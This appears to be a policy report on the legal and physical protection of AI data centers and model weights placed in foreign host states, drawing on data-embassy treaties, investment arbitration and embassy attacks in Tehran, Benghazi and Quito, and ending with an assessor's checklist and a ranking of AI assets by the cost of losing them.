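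The two governments wrote in the preamble that their agreement was "in the spirit of" the Vienna Convention, but that the Convention was not a sufficient legal framework for hosting data. According to the memorandum, the data center is not an embassy, legally or diplomatically, and the Convention does not apply to it. Estonia's privileges come only from the 2017 treaty.

Under Article 3 of that treaty, Luxembourg officials may not enter the premises without approval from Estonia's authorized representative. The premises are also immune from search, requisition, attachment and execution, in almost the same words as Article 22 of the Vienna Convention. Unlike with an embassy, Luxembourg may presume approval if a fire or other danger requires immediate action. This exception is sensible given the risk from batteries and diesel fuel, but anyone worried about model weights would want to add a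 rule on who accompanies the firefighters and who inspects the racks afterwards.

Article 4 is equivalent to the Vienna Convention's special duty of protection. Luxembourg must take all appropriate measures against intrusion or damage, and measures count as appropriate if they match the protection Luxembourg gives itself. The memorandum adds that the building's physical security should meet NATO standards. An inspector could compare the Estonian rooms with Luxembourg's own, which makes this a clearer test than the Convention's "all appropriate steps". But a host that guards its own ministries poorly could guard a foreign data center just as poorly without breaking the rule.

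The treaty leaves out the Vienna Convention's language on the mission's peace and dignity, so it gives Luxembourg no extra reason to restrict protests outside the data center.

Article 5 protects the equipment from every form of legal process. Article 6 classifies all the data and information systems stored there as archives of the Republic of Estonia. This removes the argument over whether a database is an archive and whether it belongs to the mission or to another part of the government. Estonia may use encryption and send official communications by diplomatic courier. If a major emergency interrupts communications, the site gets the same priority as a diplomatic mission.

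A US agreement could copy much of this. One sentence declaring the model weights on a site to be protected archives, whoever owned them, would settle most of the uncertainty about Article 24. But the host would have to agree to extend a privilege designed for government files to a company's commercial asset. Luxembourg did not do that in its treaty with Estonia, which covers equipment and licenses that Estonia owns and data that Estonia stores.

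The treaty has two other limits. It gives no privileges or immunities to anyone, so an Estonian technician in the data center has the same legal position as any other visitor. It also doesn't displace local law in the way people sometimes suppose. Under Article 8, international and EU law govern the agreement itself, with Luxembourg's laws as a supplement where applicable, although Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, described the site as "our territory, our jurisdiction" (Euronews, 2019). Disputes go to three arbitrators.

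Luxembourg also keeps physical control. According to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), the data embassy is inside a data center that the Luxembourg government owns. Luxembourg leases the space to Estonia and must provide it in full working condition.

Estonia could accept that because it feared an attack that would wipe out its servers at home, and a second copy in a friendly country would help keep the state running. e-Estonia (2020), the government's digital promotion service, listed ten strategic datasets for backup there, including court files and the land, business and population registries. Both countries also belong to the EU and NATO.

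The balance is different for model weights, because the owner can easily keep backup copies at home and every extra copy abroad gives thieves another target. Estonia's treaty shows that a host will promise inviolability to another government, but it is weaker evidence that the host would keep that promise if its own intelligence service badly wanted what was on the disks.

Luxembourg signed a similar agreement with Monaco in 2021. Monaco is also a small, friendly state that wanted a safe copy of its government's data, so the second treaty does not test the model much further.

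### Bahrain's law and the Saudi draft

A host can also offer legal protection through its own legislation. This is faster than a treaty and can cover many companies at once, but the host can later repeal it.

Bahrain's 2018 law on cloud services for foreign parties mainly concerns jurisdiction. Data that a foreign customer stores in Bahrain can remain subject to the law and courts of the customer's own country, if Bahrain has recognized that country for this purpose. This helps a bank that worries about a Bahraini judge ordering disclosure of its records. The law does not make the data center inviolable or give the police a special duty to protect it.

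Saudi Arabia has proposed legal protection closer to an embassy's. Its Communications, Space and Technology Commission published a draft Global AI Hub Law on April 14, 2025, and invited comments until May 14 (Middle East Briefing, *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*, 2025). Under the draft, a hub can be a whole data center or a physically isolated and clearly marked section of one (Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025).

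Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law has three kinds of hub. A foreign government, called the guest country, would run a Private Hub, and Saudi Arabia would recognize the hub's sovereign immunities and privileges, according to Bird & Bird's *KSA* (2025). An approved operator would run an Extended Hub and take full responsibility for compliance. The operator could serve itself or others under the guest country's laws, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). A Virtual Hub would be an ordinary data center run by a local provider, but foreign law would govern the data inside.

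The Extended Hub is the type that could suit a US AI company. The company could be the operator and the United States the guest country, so American law would apply to a site that a private business ran for profit, an arrangement the Vienna Convention doesn't provide for. But the US government would have to agree to take part, and would presumably want a say in how the company secured the site. A Private Hub would give stronger protection, but it would have to belong to the US government. A Virtual Hub would leave the machines with a Saudi provider, which is a poor fit for an owner who mainly fears that someone will copy the weights.

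The 120-day limit for termination is a serious drawback. By comparison, Estonia would have two years to move its registries out of Luxembourg. An AI company might be able to delete its weights in an afternoon, but moving or replacing tens of thousands of chips within four months would be very difficult, and the host would know that when renegotiating terms.

CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide from an international law firm, still described the proposal as a draft in May 2026, and there was no sign of its enactment by early December. The draft is about who governs hosted data and, as CMS points out, would not regulate AI systems despite its name.

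Saudi Arabia has new rules for a cloud-computing special economic zone, which were due to take effect on April 16, 2026. Licensed companies there are exempt from the ordinary Saudi laws on companies, commercial registration and trade names, but Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia Approves Governance Regulations For Four Special Economic Zones* (2026) cautions that they are still subject to other Saudi laws. The exemptions simplify corporate regulation, but they are no reason to assume that police would need a company's permission to enter its premises.

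### Status-of-forces agreements

The United States already protects valuable and secret equipment on military bases abroad. A status-of-forces agreement sets out the legal position of one country's troops in another, including which country can prosecute them. The best-known is the 1951 agreement among NATO members, which lets visiting forces police the camps and other premises they occupy by agreement with the host. It also commits each member to seek the laws it considers necessary to protect the others' installations, equipment and official information. Other agreements often add detailed rules on particular bases.

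A US military base offers the strongest physical security of the available arrangements. American soldiers can carry weapons, control the gate and check everyone who leaves. Host police usually enter only under agreed procedures, though the base remains the host's territory.

A status of forces agreement is a poor fit for a commercial data center. These agreements cover a military force and the civilians who support it, so a site selling inference to local businesses would need a military purpose or a new agreement. Many host governments would find it politically awkward to have foreign troops guarding a private company's servers. A data center that serves the military is also much more likely to be a lawful target in a war. This option makes most sense for models that the US government runs for defense work on an existing base.

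### Investment treaties

Many governments have signed investment treaties protecting foreign investors' property. These often include a clause on "full protection and security", which traditionally requires the host state to take reasonable care to protect the property from physical harm. This clause is the closest equivalent in commercial law to Article 22(2), and a company can usually enforce it through international arbitration without its own government's help.

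Sri Lanka lost the first major modern case on the clause. In January 1987, fighting between government forces and Tamil rebels destroyed a shrimp farm partly owned by a Hong Kong company, Asian Agricultural Products. The company argued that the treaty between Britain and Sri Lanka guaranteed its property against harm. In 1990 the tribunal disagreed, holding that the clause required due diligence but did not make the state responsible for all harm. It still found Sri Lanka liable because the government, which suspected some of the farm's workers of helping the rebels, should have tried to get them removed through the farm's managers before launching an armed operation. The company had asked for about $8 million and received $460,000.

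A later case involved a much clearer failure by the government. Soldiers looted the Kinshasa battery factory of American Manufacturing & Trading in 1991 and again in 1993. In 1997 the tribunal ruled that Zaire had breached its investment treaty with the United States because it had taken no measures to protect the property. It awarded the company $9 million. The company did not have to show that the government had ordered the looting.

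These cases follow the same logic as embassy protection, but the investor gets money, years later. That is a decent remedy for a burned server hall but a bad one for stolen weights, since the thief keeps the model. The company would also struggle to prove theft by the host's intelligence service or to value the loss.

Some tribunals have read the full protection and security clause as covering legal as well as physical security, which might help against a host that used its courts to obtain a company's data. Newer US treaties rule out that reading by defining the clause as the level of police protection that customary international law requires. Under such a treaty, a government would probably be in breach if it ignored a gang breaking into a data center, but probably not if it failed to notice someone copying files over a network.

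Few US agreements protect investment in the Gulf, where some of the largest overseas AI projects are planned. The United States has an investment treaty with Bahrain, in force since 2001, and a free trade agreement with Oman, in force since 2009, that includes an investment chapter. It has neither kind of agreement in force with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar or Kuwait. Its framework agreements with those four set up talks on trade and investment but give companies no right to bring a claim.

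A US company might get around the gap by owning the data center through a subsidiary in a country that does have a treaty with the host, as investors often do. It has to set this up early, because tribunals refuse claims from companies that restructure once a dispute is foreseeable. In 2015, a tribunal refused for this reason to hear Philip Morris's challenge to Australia's tobacco packaging rules, which the company had brought through its Hong Kong subsidiary.

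### Contracts and export licenses

Most companies will rely on contracts. A company can ask the host government to promise a police post, a response time, advance notice of searches and arbitration outside the host country. A contract with only a local data center operator can require locked doors but can't bind the police.

Contracts are more useful when the site depends on American chips, because the United States can attach security conditions to an export license and refuse the next license if the site breaches them. This partly makes up for the lack of reciprocity, since a host country with no data centers of its own in the United States may still want more chips.

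Saudi Arabia's draft law seems to be part of such a bargain. Analysts and industry insiders told Computer Weekly in 2025 that the promise of embassy-like status would help the kingdom obtain chips that US export controls then restricted. The same week, before the law had passed, Nvidia announced a deal to ship 18,000 chips to Saudi Arabia. Washington should settle the legal terms before the chips arrive, because it will have less leverage afterward.

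### A Vienna Convention for digital embassies

Switzerland and the World Economic Forum have promoted the idea of a common framework for "digital embassies", which are data centers in one country that host another country's data or AI systems under the second country's law. Supporters compare the framework to the Vienna Convention.

Supporters point out that few countries can build the data centers that advanced AI needs, because chips, cheap power and expertise are concentrated in a small number of places. A country without them could rent capacity abroad and still apply its own laws to its citizens' data and its own models. It could also survive a disaster at home, as Estonia planned to do. Ukraine hurriedly moved government data to foreign cloud servers after Russia invaded in 2022, and a legal framework agreed beforehand would have helped. At present each pair of governments has to negotiate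 from the beginning, and the smaller one may have to accept whatever the host offers. Common rules would make agreements quicker, and a government that broke them would offend every signatory.

These are good arguments for government data, and they also apply to AI models that a country trains for public services but has nowhere to run.

The first objection is that a data vault is not an embassy. The International Court of Justice called the burdens of diplomatic law "weighty obligations" that host states accept for the sake of friendly relations, but servers do no diplomatic work that would need immunity. A host may also fear that a building its police cannot enter will shelter fraud or illegal surveillance, and it can't expel a server as it would a diplomat. Luxembourg's memorandum partly supports the objection, since the government granted the privileges but denied that it was creating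 an embassy.

Supporters can adequately answer that states can grant immunity for any purpose they find worthwhile. International organizations have immunities without being embassies, and Luxembourg hosted data centers for several of them before it hosted Estonia's. The arrangement's name matters less than whether it lists the permitted uses and gives the host a way to end it.

The objection has more force against a commercial AI site. Estonia's servers in Luxembourg hold Estonian records, which Luxembourg's police rarely have a reason to want. A US company selling inference in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi would handle requests from local people and businesses. If one of them used the model to plan a crime, the host would want the records without having to ask Washington for permission. An agreement is more likely to last if it gives the host a defined legal route to records about its own residents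 but keeps the weights off limits. The Saudi definition of a hub as an isolated section of a data center suggests how to do this physically, by putting the weights in a locked area with its own rules.

The second objection, which is the more serious one for model weights, is that legal status cannot replace physical control. The host controls the roads and the power supply, and in Luxembourg's case it owns the building. A convention would make it unlawful for soldiers to enter but would not physically stop them. That legal protection matters a good deal to courts, creditors, prosecutors and police acting in the open, and governments that care about their reputation mostly obey such rules. But it would do much less to deter an intelligence service that expected to copy the weights unnoticed.

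Embassies face the same problem, which is one reason they add their own guards and vaults. An AI company can encrypt a model's weights in storage and keep the keys at home, but the model has to be decrypted on the chips to answer requests. Some newer chips can keep a model encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. That makes copying harder, though a host with physical possession of the machines and plenty of time could still attack them.

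## Judging whether a host state will and can protect the site

A host's duty to protect a site, whether under a treaty or a contract, helps only if the host's leaders want the site protected and have forces that can reach it in time. An assessor should judge willingness and ability separately, because an owner can do far more about a weak police force than about a hostile government.

Even a fortified site depends on the host state for protection. The Congressional Research Service cites observers who think that no embassy, however well fortified, can withstand sustained mob violence without help from the host's forces.

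Diplomatic missions offer an example of each way a host can fail. In Tehran in 1979, a government with capable forces let a crowd seize the US embassy and then endorsed the seizure. In Benghazi in 2012, the Libyan government had almost no forces to send when militants attacked the US mission. In Quito in 2024, Ecuador's own police broke into the Mexican embassy.

### Tehran: a host that approved the seizure

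An assessor visiting the US embassy in Tehran in October 1979 would have had good reasons to trust the host. Armed men had attacked the embassy in February, soon after the revolution, and captured the ambassador and his staff, but Revolutionary Guards sent by the new government quickly freed them. The prime minister then wrote to express regret, promised to prevent a repeat and offered to pay for the damage.

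On October 21, US diplomats told Iran that Washington would admit the deposed shah, and asked Iran to protect the embassy. The foreign minister promised to do so, and repeated the promise the next day. On November 1, about 5,000 demonstrators marched outside the embassy and the police kept them out. Tehran's police chief visited the embassy, and its acting head reported to Washington that the chief was taking the job "very seriously".

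Three days later, several hundred armed militants overran the compound. The International Court of Justice (1980) found that the Iranian guards made no apparent effort to stop them. The attackers took more than two hours to reach the upper floor of the main building and another hour to take control of the vault. During that time, embassy staff phoned the Foreign Ministry for help, and the acting head of the embassy, who was at the ministry, asked in person. No help came in time. The militants took the staff hostage and ransacked the archives.

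The Court divided the events into two phases, the first of which was the attack itself. It did not hold Iran responsible for the militants' actions in that phase, because it lacked proof that any state body had sent them. Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's religious leader, had urged students to step up their attacks on the United States, but the Court considered this too general to count as an order to invade the embassy.

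Iran had still violated the Vienna Convention by doing nothing. The Court found that the authorities knew their obligations, knew that the embassy urgently needed help, had the means to provide it and completely failed to do so.

The Court inferred that Iran had the means to protect the US embassy from what its forces did on other occasions. They had rescued the same embassy in February and protected it on November 1. Two days after the seizure, they cleared militants out of an Iraqi consulate, and in January 1980 they protected the Soviet embassy from a large mob. An assessor can make the same comparison in advance by checking whether the police protect American sites as well as those of other countries.

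The second phase began when the government endorsed the seizure. Khomeini praised the militants on November 5, and on November 17 he decreed that the embassy and the hostages would remain as they were until the United States handed over the shah and his property. In the Court's view, this approval made the occupation an act of the Iranian state and the militants its agents. Iran was now violating the ban on entering the embassy as well as the duty to protect it.

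Iran's foreign minister wrote to the Court that the hostages were a marginal part of a much larger problem that included 25 years of American interference. The Court replied that Iran had not used the remedies that diplomatic law provides for spying, which are expelling diplomats and breaking off relations.

Iran's promises to protect the embassy failed partly because the officials who made them did not control events. The prime minister resigned the day after the attack, and Khomeini outranked the ministers who had given the assurances. The attack was triggered by the US decision to admit the Shah, which had nothing to do with how the embassy behaved. A data center could face a similar threat if Washington imposed sanctions on its host or sheltered one of the host's exiled opponents.

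A host could also take over a data center in two phases, letting a crowd occupy it and then refusing to give it back until Washington made a concession. The Court's reasoning would apply, provided the host had a treaty duty to protect the site. The closest precedent for a company is the Court's ruling on two private Americans among the hostages. It held that Iran had also breached the 1955 Treaty of Amity, a commercial treaty that promised each country's nationals "the most constant protection and security".

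### Benghazi: a host that could not protect

The US compound in Benghazi covered about eight acres and was surrounded by a wall. The main armed protection from the Libyan side was supposed to be four members of the February 17 Martyrs' Brigade, a militia loosely tied to the government, who lived on the compound, but one was away on the day of the attack. A private company, Blue Mountain Libya, supplied five unarmed guards per shift to work the gates and raise the alarm. The post had no Marines, but five armed Diplomatic Security agents were there that night, two of whom had come with Ambassador Stevens.

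According to the Accountability Review Board for Benghazi, which investigated the attack for the State Department, the Americans had asked for a police car outside at all hours, but one was there only some of the time. On September 11, 2012, a police car left at 9:42 p.m., about when the attack began. Dozens of attackers got through the main gate so quickly that the Board suspected fleeing guards had left it open.

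The militia's barracks were less than two kilometers (1.2 miles) away, but only a few of its members arrived, nearly an hour later. A US security team from a second American site, the Annex, tried to get local forces to help and then set out without them. Stevens and a colleague died of smoke inhalation after the attackers set fire to their building. Mortar fire killed two American security officers at the Annex the next morning.

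The Board held the attackers solely responsible for the deaths, but it also criticized most of those responsible for protecting the compound. It called the Libyan government's response "profoundly lacking" and attributed this to weak capacity and the near absence of central government influence in the city. Officials in Washington had refused repeated requests for more agents. Excluding a military team lent by the embassy in Tripoli, the compound had its intended five agents on only 23 days between January 1 and September 9.

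The Libyan government did try to help. It arranged for another militia to help the surviving Americans reach the airport, and supplied a military plane that flew some of them to Tripoli. A willing but weak host tends to respond this way, asking others for help and lending what it has, but a site under attack may have only minutes, so that help may come too late.

The militia had responded reasonably well to two small bombings earlier in the year, which made it look more reliable than it was. By September its members were refusing to escort American vehicles because of a dispute over pay and hours. According to the Congressional Research Service, they earned $28 a day. Anyone relying on local forces should find out whether those forces are paid on time.

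The Board listed 20 violent or threatening incidents between March and August 2012, most of them in Benghazi. A bomb blew a hole in the compound's wall in June. Britain closed its mission there after attackers fired on its ambassador's convoy, and the Red Cross left in August. The Board thought that people who live with constant violence come to regard it as normal, so each time it takes a worse incident to make them reconsider staying.

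The Benghazi compound also had no clear status. The Board wrote that it "was never a consulate and never formally notified to the Libyan government". The State Department classed it as a temporary residence, although people worked there full time. It therefore didn't have to meet the security standards for offices and couldn't receive money from the department's main building budget. Libyan officials clearly knew about the compound, since the Americans had asked them for a police car. The missing notification would have made it harder to argue that Libya owed the compound an embassy's protection, but the temporary classification did more immediate harm because it gave the compound little claim on money or staff from Washington.

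A company could make the same mistake with a rented server hall that it calls a pilot project. The hall might start with test workloads and later hold the company's best model, without anyone applying the security rules for a permanent site or telling the host state that the contents had changed.

The Board advised the State Department to stop relying so heavily on host governments at its most dangerous posts. That advice suits an embassy, which may need to be in a dangerous place to do its work, but a company can usually serve the same customers from a data center in a safer country.

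### Quito: a host that broke in

Jorge Glas, a former vice president of Ecuador with criminal convictions, took refuge in the Mexican embassy in Quito in December 2023. Mexico granted him asylum on April 5, 2024. Within hours, Ecuadorian police forced their way in and arrested him. Mexico said about 15 special operations agents took part, according to the International Court of Justice's *Mexico institutes proceedings against Ecuador* (2024).

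Ecuador's government raided Mexico's embassy to seize one man inside and was willing to accept the consequences. It was strong enough to protect the embassy, and the country was not in a revolution. Mexico broke off relations, withdrew its staff and sued Ecuador at the International Court of Justice. Reuters' *World Court rejects Mexico request for measures against Ecuador* (2024) reported that Ecuador sued Mexico in return. The raid drew wide condemnation in Latin America, but Ecuador kept the man in custody.

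This is the most worrying of these cases for a site holding valuable weights. A host can have good police, a normal relationship with the United States and a decent record with embassies, and still break the rules once it badly wants something in the building. For example, a prosecutor might want a suspect's conversations with an AI model, or the security service might want the model itself.

### Why most hosts protect most missions

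These failures are memorable partly because they are rare. The START research group's count of attacks on US missions and diplomats averages about 12 a year. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of 273 "significant" attacks between 1998 and 2012, or about 18 a year. Across roughly 285 posts, that averages one significant attack per post about every 16 years.

Posts vary widely around this average, since an embassy in a war zone faces far more attacks than one in a quiet capital. In early 2012, the State Department rated the terrorism threat as high or critical at more than half its posts. Even if every significant attack had hit one of those posts, each would have had one about every eight years on average.

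Neither count measures how often the host was at fault. Some attacks happen despite a good police response, and some host violations, such as the Quito raid, involve no terrorists. The counts cover only US missions and end in 2012, so they are a rough guide at best, and they don't include thefts of model weights.

Hosts protect missions mostly because it is in their interest. One reason is the reciprocity that Denza described. For example, Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, lived in Ecuador's London embassy from 2012 to 2019 while British police waited outside to arrest him. Britain suggested in 2012 that it could remove the building's diplomatic status, but it never did, and the police entered only when Ecuador invited them. Entering without consent might have given other countries an excuse to enter British embassies.

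Under reciprocity, a host that fails to protect an embassy mainly risks losing its own embassy in the other country, along with the visas, trade talks and intelligence contacts that go with it. The wronged country may not storm the host's embassy in return, and that embassy stays protected even if the two countries break off relations.

Hosts also care about their reputation, because other ambassadors in the capital will notice if police stand aside during an attack. A government that needs another country's trade, loans or weapons also has good reason to keep that country's embassy safe. Iran's new leaders had the opposite incentive in 1979, since defying the United States won them support at home. The risk of reciprocal treatment didn't stop them either, although Iran still had an embassy in Washington.

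### Which incentives carry over to an AI site

Few host countries have data centers in the United States that would make protection reciprocal, but some have other assets there. The Gulf states' sovereign wealth funds own large American investments, and in March 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced plans to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Even a fraction of that would give Washington assets to freeze if the UAE failed to protect a site, while a poorer host with few assets in the United States would have less to lose.

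A data center brings a host investment, tax revenue, computing capacity and prestige, though few permanent jobs. Seizing it would give the host the chips, any customer data it could read and perhaps the model weights. The chips would keep working, but the host might struggle to get repairs, software updates and replacements, and it would risk losing its next shipment.

A host can pressure a company more easily than it can seize the site. It could raise the price of electricity, delay a permit, open a tax investigation or detain a local manager until the company handed over some records. The economist Raymond Vernon called a version of this problem the "obsolescing bargain". Before a foreign company builds a mine, the host has to offer good terms, but once the mine is there and can't be moved, the host can demand more. AI chips are less exposed than mines because they become outdated within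 several years, and the host has to stay on good terms to get new ones. The buildings and power lines last much longer, so they are more exposed than the chips.

A host seeking investment may protect a data center better than an embassy. An embassy brings in little money and sometimes embarrasses the government, whereas a data center is a project the government has chosen and probably boasted about. Letting a mob burn it down would frighten off other investors. Pakistan, for example, created a force of about 15,000 soldiers and paramilitary troops to protect Chinese-backed projects and their workers. But a willing host may still be unable to prevent attacks. Despite this force, attackers killed five Chinese engineers in March 2024 and two more Chinese nationals near Karachi's airport that October.

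The argument that a host state will protect the site because it wants investment is strong for harm that investors would notice and weak for other threats.

| Threat to the site | Who would find out | What the host would lose | How much its wish for investment helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mob or arson | Everyone | Computing capacity, and investors' confidence | A lot |
| Open seizure by the host | Everyone | New chips, and perhaps assets in the United States | A lot, while it wants more chips |
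| Pressure through permits, power or taxes | The company, which may keep quiet | Some goodwill | Little once the site is built |
| Another country's spies copying the weights | Perhaps nobody | Little, since it can say it was a victim too | Little |
| The host's own spies copying the weights | Perhaps nobody | A great deal, but only if someone catches them | Little |

A host state has a stronger incentive to take a model's weights if it can do so secretly. Suppose it would gain G from the weights and lose L if the United States found out, and that the chance of discovery is p. If nothing else matters to the host, taking the weights is worthwhile when G is greater than p × L. If L is $20 billion in canceled chips and investment, an open seizure, which is certain to be discovered, is worthwhile only if the host values the weights at more than $20 billion. If its spies have only a 5 percent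 chance of being caught, the expected cost falls to $1 billion, which a government that wants its own frontier model might accept.

The figures are invented, but the comparison is useful. Trade deals and threats of sanctions mostly affect L. The owner of the weights can also raise p through better monitoring and tamper detection, or lower G by keeping its most valuable models elsewhere.

### What happens after a breach

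A government can respond to a breach by protesting, expelling diplomats, closing its mission or breaking off relations. Britain did most of this in 2011, after protesters stormed its embassy in Tehran. It evacuated its staff and gave Iran 48 hours to close its embassy in London. Such steps harm the injured country as well as the host, and Britain didn't reopen its embassy until 2015. A company can't take these steps itself and would have to ask its own government to act.

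Governments can sometimes settle damage to diplomatic sites by negotiating compensation. In 1999, Chinese crowds damaged US diplomatic buildings after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. That December, China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage and the United States agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy. The settlement was possible because both governments wanted to repair the relationship.

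International courts have a weaker record when a host refuses to cooperate. In December 1979 the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages and return the embassy, and Iran's foreign minister publicly rejected the order the next day. In its final judgment of May 1980, the court ruled against Iran by 13 votes to 2 and unanimously ordered the hostages' release, but Iran kept holding them. The UN Security Council had twice called for their release. Ten of its fifteen members then voted for economic sanctions, but a permanent member vetoed the proposal.

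Mexico asked the International Court of Justice for emergency measures to protect its embassy and other property in Ecuador. Ecuador had already promised, in a note of April 9, 2024, to respect and protect the embassy's premises, property and archives, according to JURIST's *ICJ rejects Mexico’s request for preventive measures against Ecuador to protect embassy* (2024). The judges unanimously declined the request because Ecuador's assurances meant it was not urgent, AP (2024) reported. They did not rule on whether the raid was legal. Ecuador gave these assurances after it had already taken what it wanted, and a host in that position can easily promise to protect the site.

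The United States has since given up the agreements that let it sue Iran. The Court could hear most of that case because both countries had joined an optional protocol to the Vienna Convention that let either one sue the other over a breach. In October 2018, the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from the protocol, days after the Palestinians had used it to challenge the US embassy's move to Jerusalem. The same day, it said it would end the 1955 treaty with Iran, which had covered the two private hostages.

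The Vienna Convention still binds host states, but the United States can no longer use the convention's optional protocol to take a host to the International Court of Justice. It would need the host's consent or another treaty. A 1973 convention on crimes against diplomats might help in some cases, but it deals with attacks on people. The US government should therefore write arbitration into any agreement to protect an AI site, as Estonia and Luxembourg did for Estonia's data embassy, rather than count on the Court.

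The United States had more leverage over Iran through money. Within two weeks of the seizure of its embassy in Tehran, it stopped buying Iranian oil and froze about $12 billion in Iranian assets. A military rescue attempt failed in April 1980, and eight American servicemen died. Algeria brokered a deal, and Iran released the last 52 hostages on January 20, 1981, after 444 days. The shah's death, a change of US president and Iran's war with Iraq all played some part, so it is hard to say how much the asset freeze achieved on its own.

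American companies fared better under the settlement than the hostages did. It set up a tribunal in The Hague to hear the companies' claims against Iran. Those claims were easier to collect because the money was already set aside in a $1 billion account, which Iran had to top up whenever it fell below $500 million. The tribunal has awarded Americans more than $2.5 billion. The settlement barred the hostages from suing Iran, and Congress did not create a compensation fund for them until 2015.

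An agreement for an AI site could copy that feature by having the host put money in an account in a third country. Arbitrators would use it to pay the company if the host seized the site or failed to protect it. A host that was serious about attracting data centers might agree, and a refusal would give the company some reason to doubt the host's commitment. As with investment treaties, this would work better for burned or confiscated chips than for stolen weights.

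### Questions for an assessor

An assessor shouldn't average a host's willingness and ability to protect the site into a single score, because neither makes up for a lack of the other. If a host is willing but weak, with police who might arrive an hour late, the owner can pay for guards and training, as the United States does with its SPEAR units. If the host has excellent police but its government wants the model weights, extra police may only give that government more people at the gate, and it is better to put less there.

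1. Who promised protection, and do the police and army obey that person? Look for a written order to a named unit, and find out who commands it. In Tehran, the ministers who gave assurances could not keep them.

2. How quickly do the police arrive? Run several unannounced drills, including at night and on a public holiday. Compare the slowest response with the time the site's doors and guards could hold.

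3. Have the police protected American sites as well as others? Go through the last ten years of attacks and violent protests at embassies and foreign-owned businesses, and check when the police came and what they did.

4. Does someone pay and equip the assigned officers properly? Ask the officers as well as their commander.

5. Does the government know officially what the site is? It should have acknowledged the site in writing, along with any duty to protect it. The owner should update the notice when the site begins to hold something more valuable.

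6. Has the host entered an embassy or seized a foreign company's property? Find out what it wanted, what it paid afterwards and whether the same people are still in charge.

7. How much would the host's intelligence service gain from the weights? Consider whether the country is trying to build its own advanced models, whether its law can force local staff to help the security services and whether it has a record of stealing technology.

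8. What could the United States withhold? List the host's American assets, its next chip deliveries and any weapons or security guarantees it relies on. Then consider whether Washington would really use them over one company's data center, since it may need the host's oil or military bases more.

9. Which American decision would turn the host against the site? Sanctions, a war in the region or asylum for an opposition leader could each do it. The assessor should ask US diplomats, who may know of a dispute before the company does.

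10. What would make the owner reconsider? The Benghazi board found that officials too often treated warning signs, which it called tripwires, as information rather than as a reason to act. The owner should decide in advance what to do if, for example, the police miss two drills in a row or another foreign company leaves the country for security reasons. The State Department reviews its threat ratings every six months, which is a sensible minimum for these questions too.

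## Deciding which AI models and chips to place abroad

An owner who has assessed a host state still has to decide which AI models and chips to place there. The State Department makes the same kind of decision about classified files. It limits what each embassy holds so that a break-in exposes less, rather than sending every embassy a full set and relying on the vault to protect it.

### How embassies limit what they hold

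A US post needs more than secure storage to be allowed to keep classified material. The U.S. Department of State's *Storing and Safeguarding Classified Material* (2002) requires a post to show its regional security officer that it has a legitimate need to keep the material in a particular place, and to justify the level of classification. Convenience is not a good enough reason to store the material outside the main embassy or consulate building. The department may have changed the details since 2002.

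For example, under these rules Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, stored no classified material at stations separate from an embassy. Staff could read it at an embassy or consulate, or take it to the station for the working day, but they had to return or destroy it by close of business, so a burglar who broke in at night would have found nothing secret. A company could likewise send model weights to a foreign site for one job and erase them afterward, but this would not work for a site that serves customers around the clock, because it always needs the weights.

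The limits also depend on the threat. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department rates each post in six categories: international terrorism, local terrorism, political violence, crime, human intelligence (spies and the people they recruit) and technical threats such as listening devices. The list includes spying, which the department's older rules on local guards left out. Under the department's *Foreign Affairs Manual*, a post may have to confine classified discussions to designated areas if the technical threat is high enough.

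Posts that face critical or high threats must file classified papers apart from unclassified ones, so that staff can destroy them quickly. The U.S. Department of State's *Records Management Handbook* (2007) also tells every post to review its files regularly and keep classified ones to a minimum. These rules don't set a fixed limit on classified files for each threat level. The detailed storage standards for posts are in a separate handbook, under the authority of an interagency board.

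*Safeguarding*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires agencies to store classified information abroad in facilities the US government controls, unless a treaty or international agreement provides otherwise. If the government classified a model's weights, a commercial data center abroad could not store them unless a treaty or agreement allowed it.

The same regulations link storage to how fast help arrives. If an agency keeps Top Secret material in an open storage room with no other layers of security, someone must reach the room within five minutes of an alarm. With those layers, the limit is 15 minutes. Overseas posts have their own standards, but a data center owner could apply the same principle. A site where the slowest police drill took 40 minutes should hold less than one where guards arrive in five, unless its doors can keep intruders out for the extra time.

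Under other State Department rules, staff should copy classified documents sparingly, and only on machines under the continuous control of cleared Americans. At least once a year, someone has to check that each Top Secret document is physically there. An AI company should be able to account in the same way for every copy of its weights, including backups and the copies that engineers make for testing.

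Foreign employees of a US post may not have custody of classified material, and staff may not enter it into a computer system that foreign employees can use. Data centers would struggle to follow these rules because they rely on local technicians. A company could let those technicians repair pumps and power supplies on their own but require an escort in any room where the machines hold readable weights.

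### Sorting AI assets by the cost of losing them

The US government classifies information by the damage its disclosure would do, from "damage" for Confidential to "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. An AI company can rank its assets the same way, but it also has to consider destruction and seizure, because chips are valuable as physical objects.

| Asset | Cost of losing it | Main danger | How much the host's protection helps |
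|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of an unreleased frontier model | Very high, and permanent | Theft by a state | Little, since the host may be the thief |
| Weights of a deployed frontier model | High at first, falling as better models appear | Theft | Some against burglars, little against copying over a network |
| Weights of a smaller model | Usually low | Theft | Little, but the loss matters less |
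| Customer data | High for the customers, and permanent | Legal compulsion | None, because the host issues the order |
| Chips | Money and computing capacity | Seizure or sabotage | A lot against mobs and arsonists, none against the host |

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Its developer may keep it unreleased for months while testing it and adding safeguards. Someone who steals it during those months can use abilities that nobody else has prepared for. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for instance, the thief can exploit those flaws before anyone fixes them.

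Training a frontier model abroad exposes the training code and data as well as the finished weights, because they are all on the same machines. It also exposes checkpoints, the working copies of the partly trained model that a training run saves regularly so that it can resume after a fault. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats inference for research as similarly sensitive. Researchers often test ideas on unreleased models.

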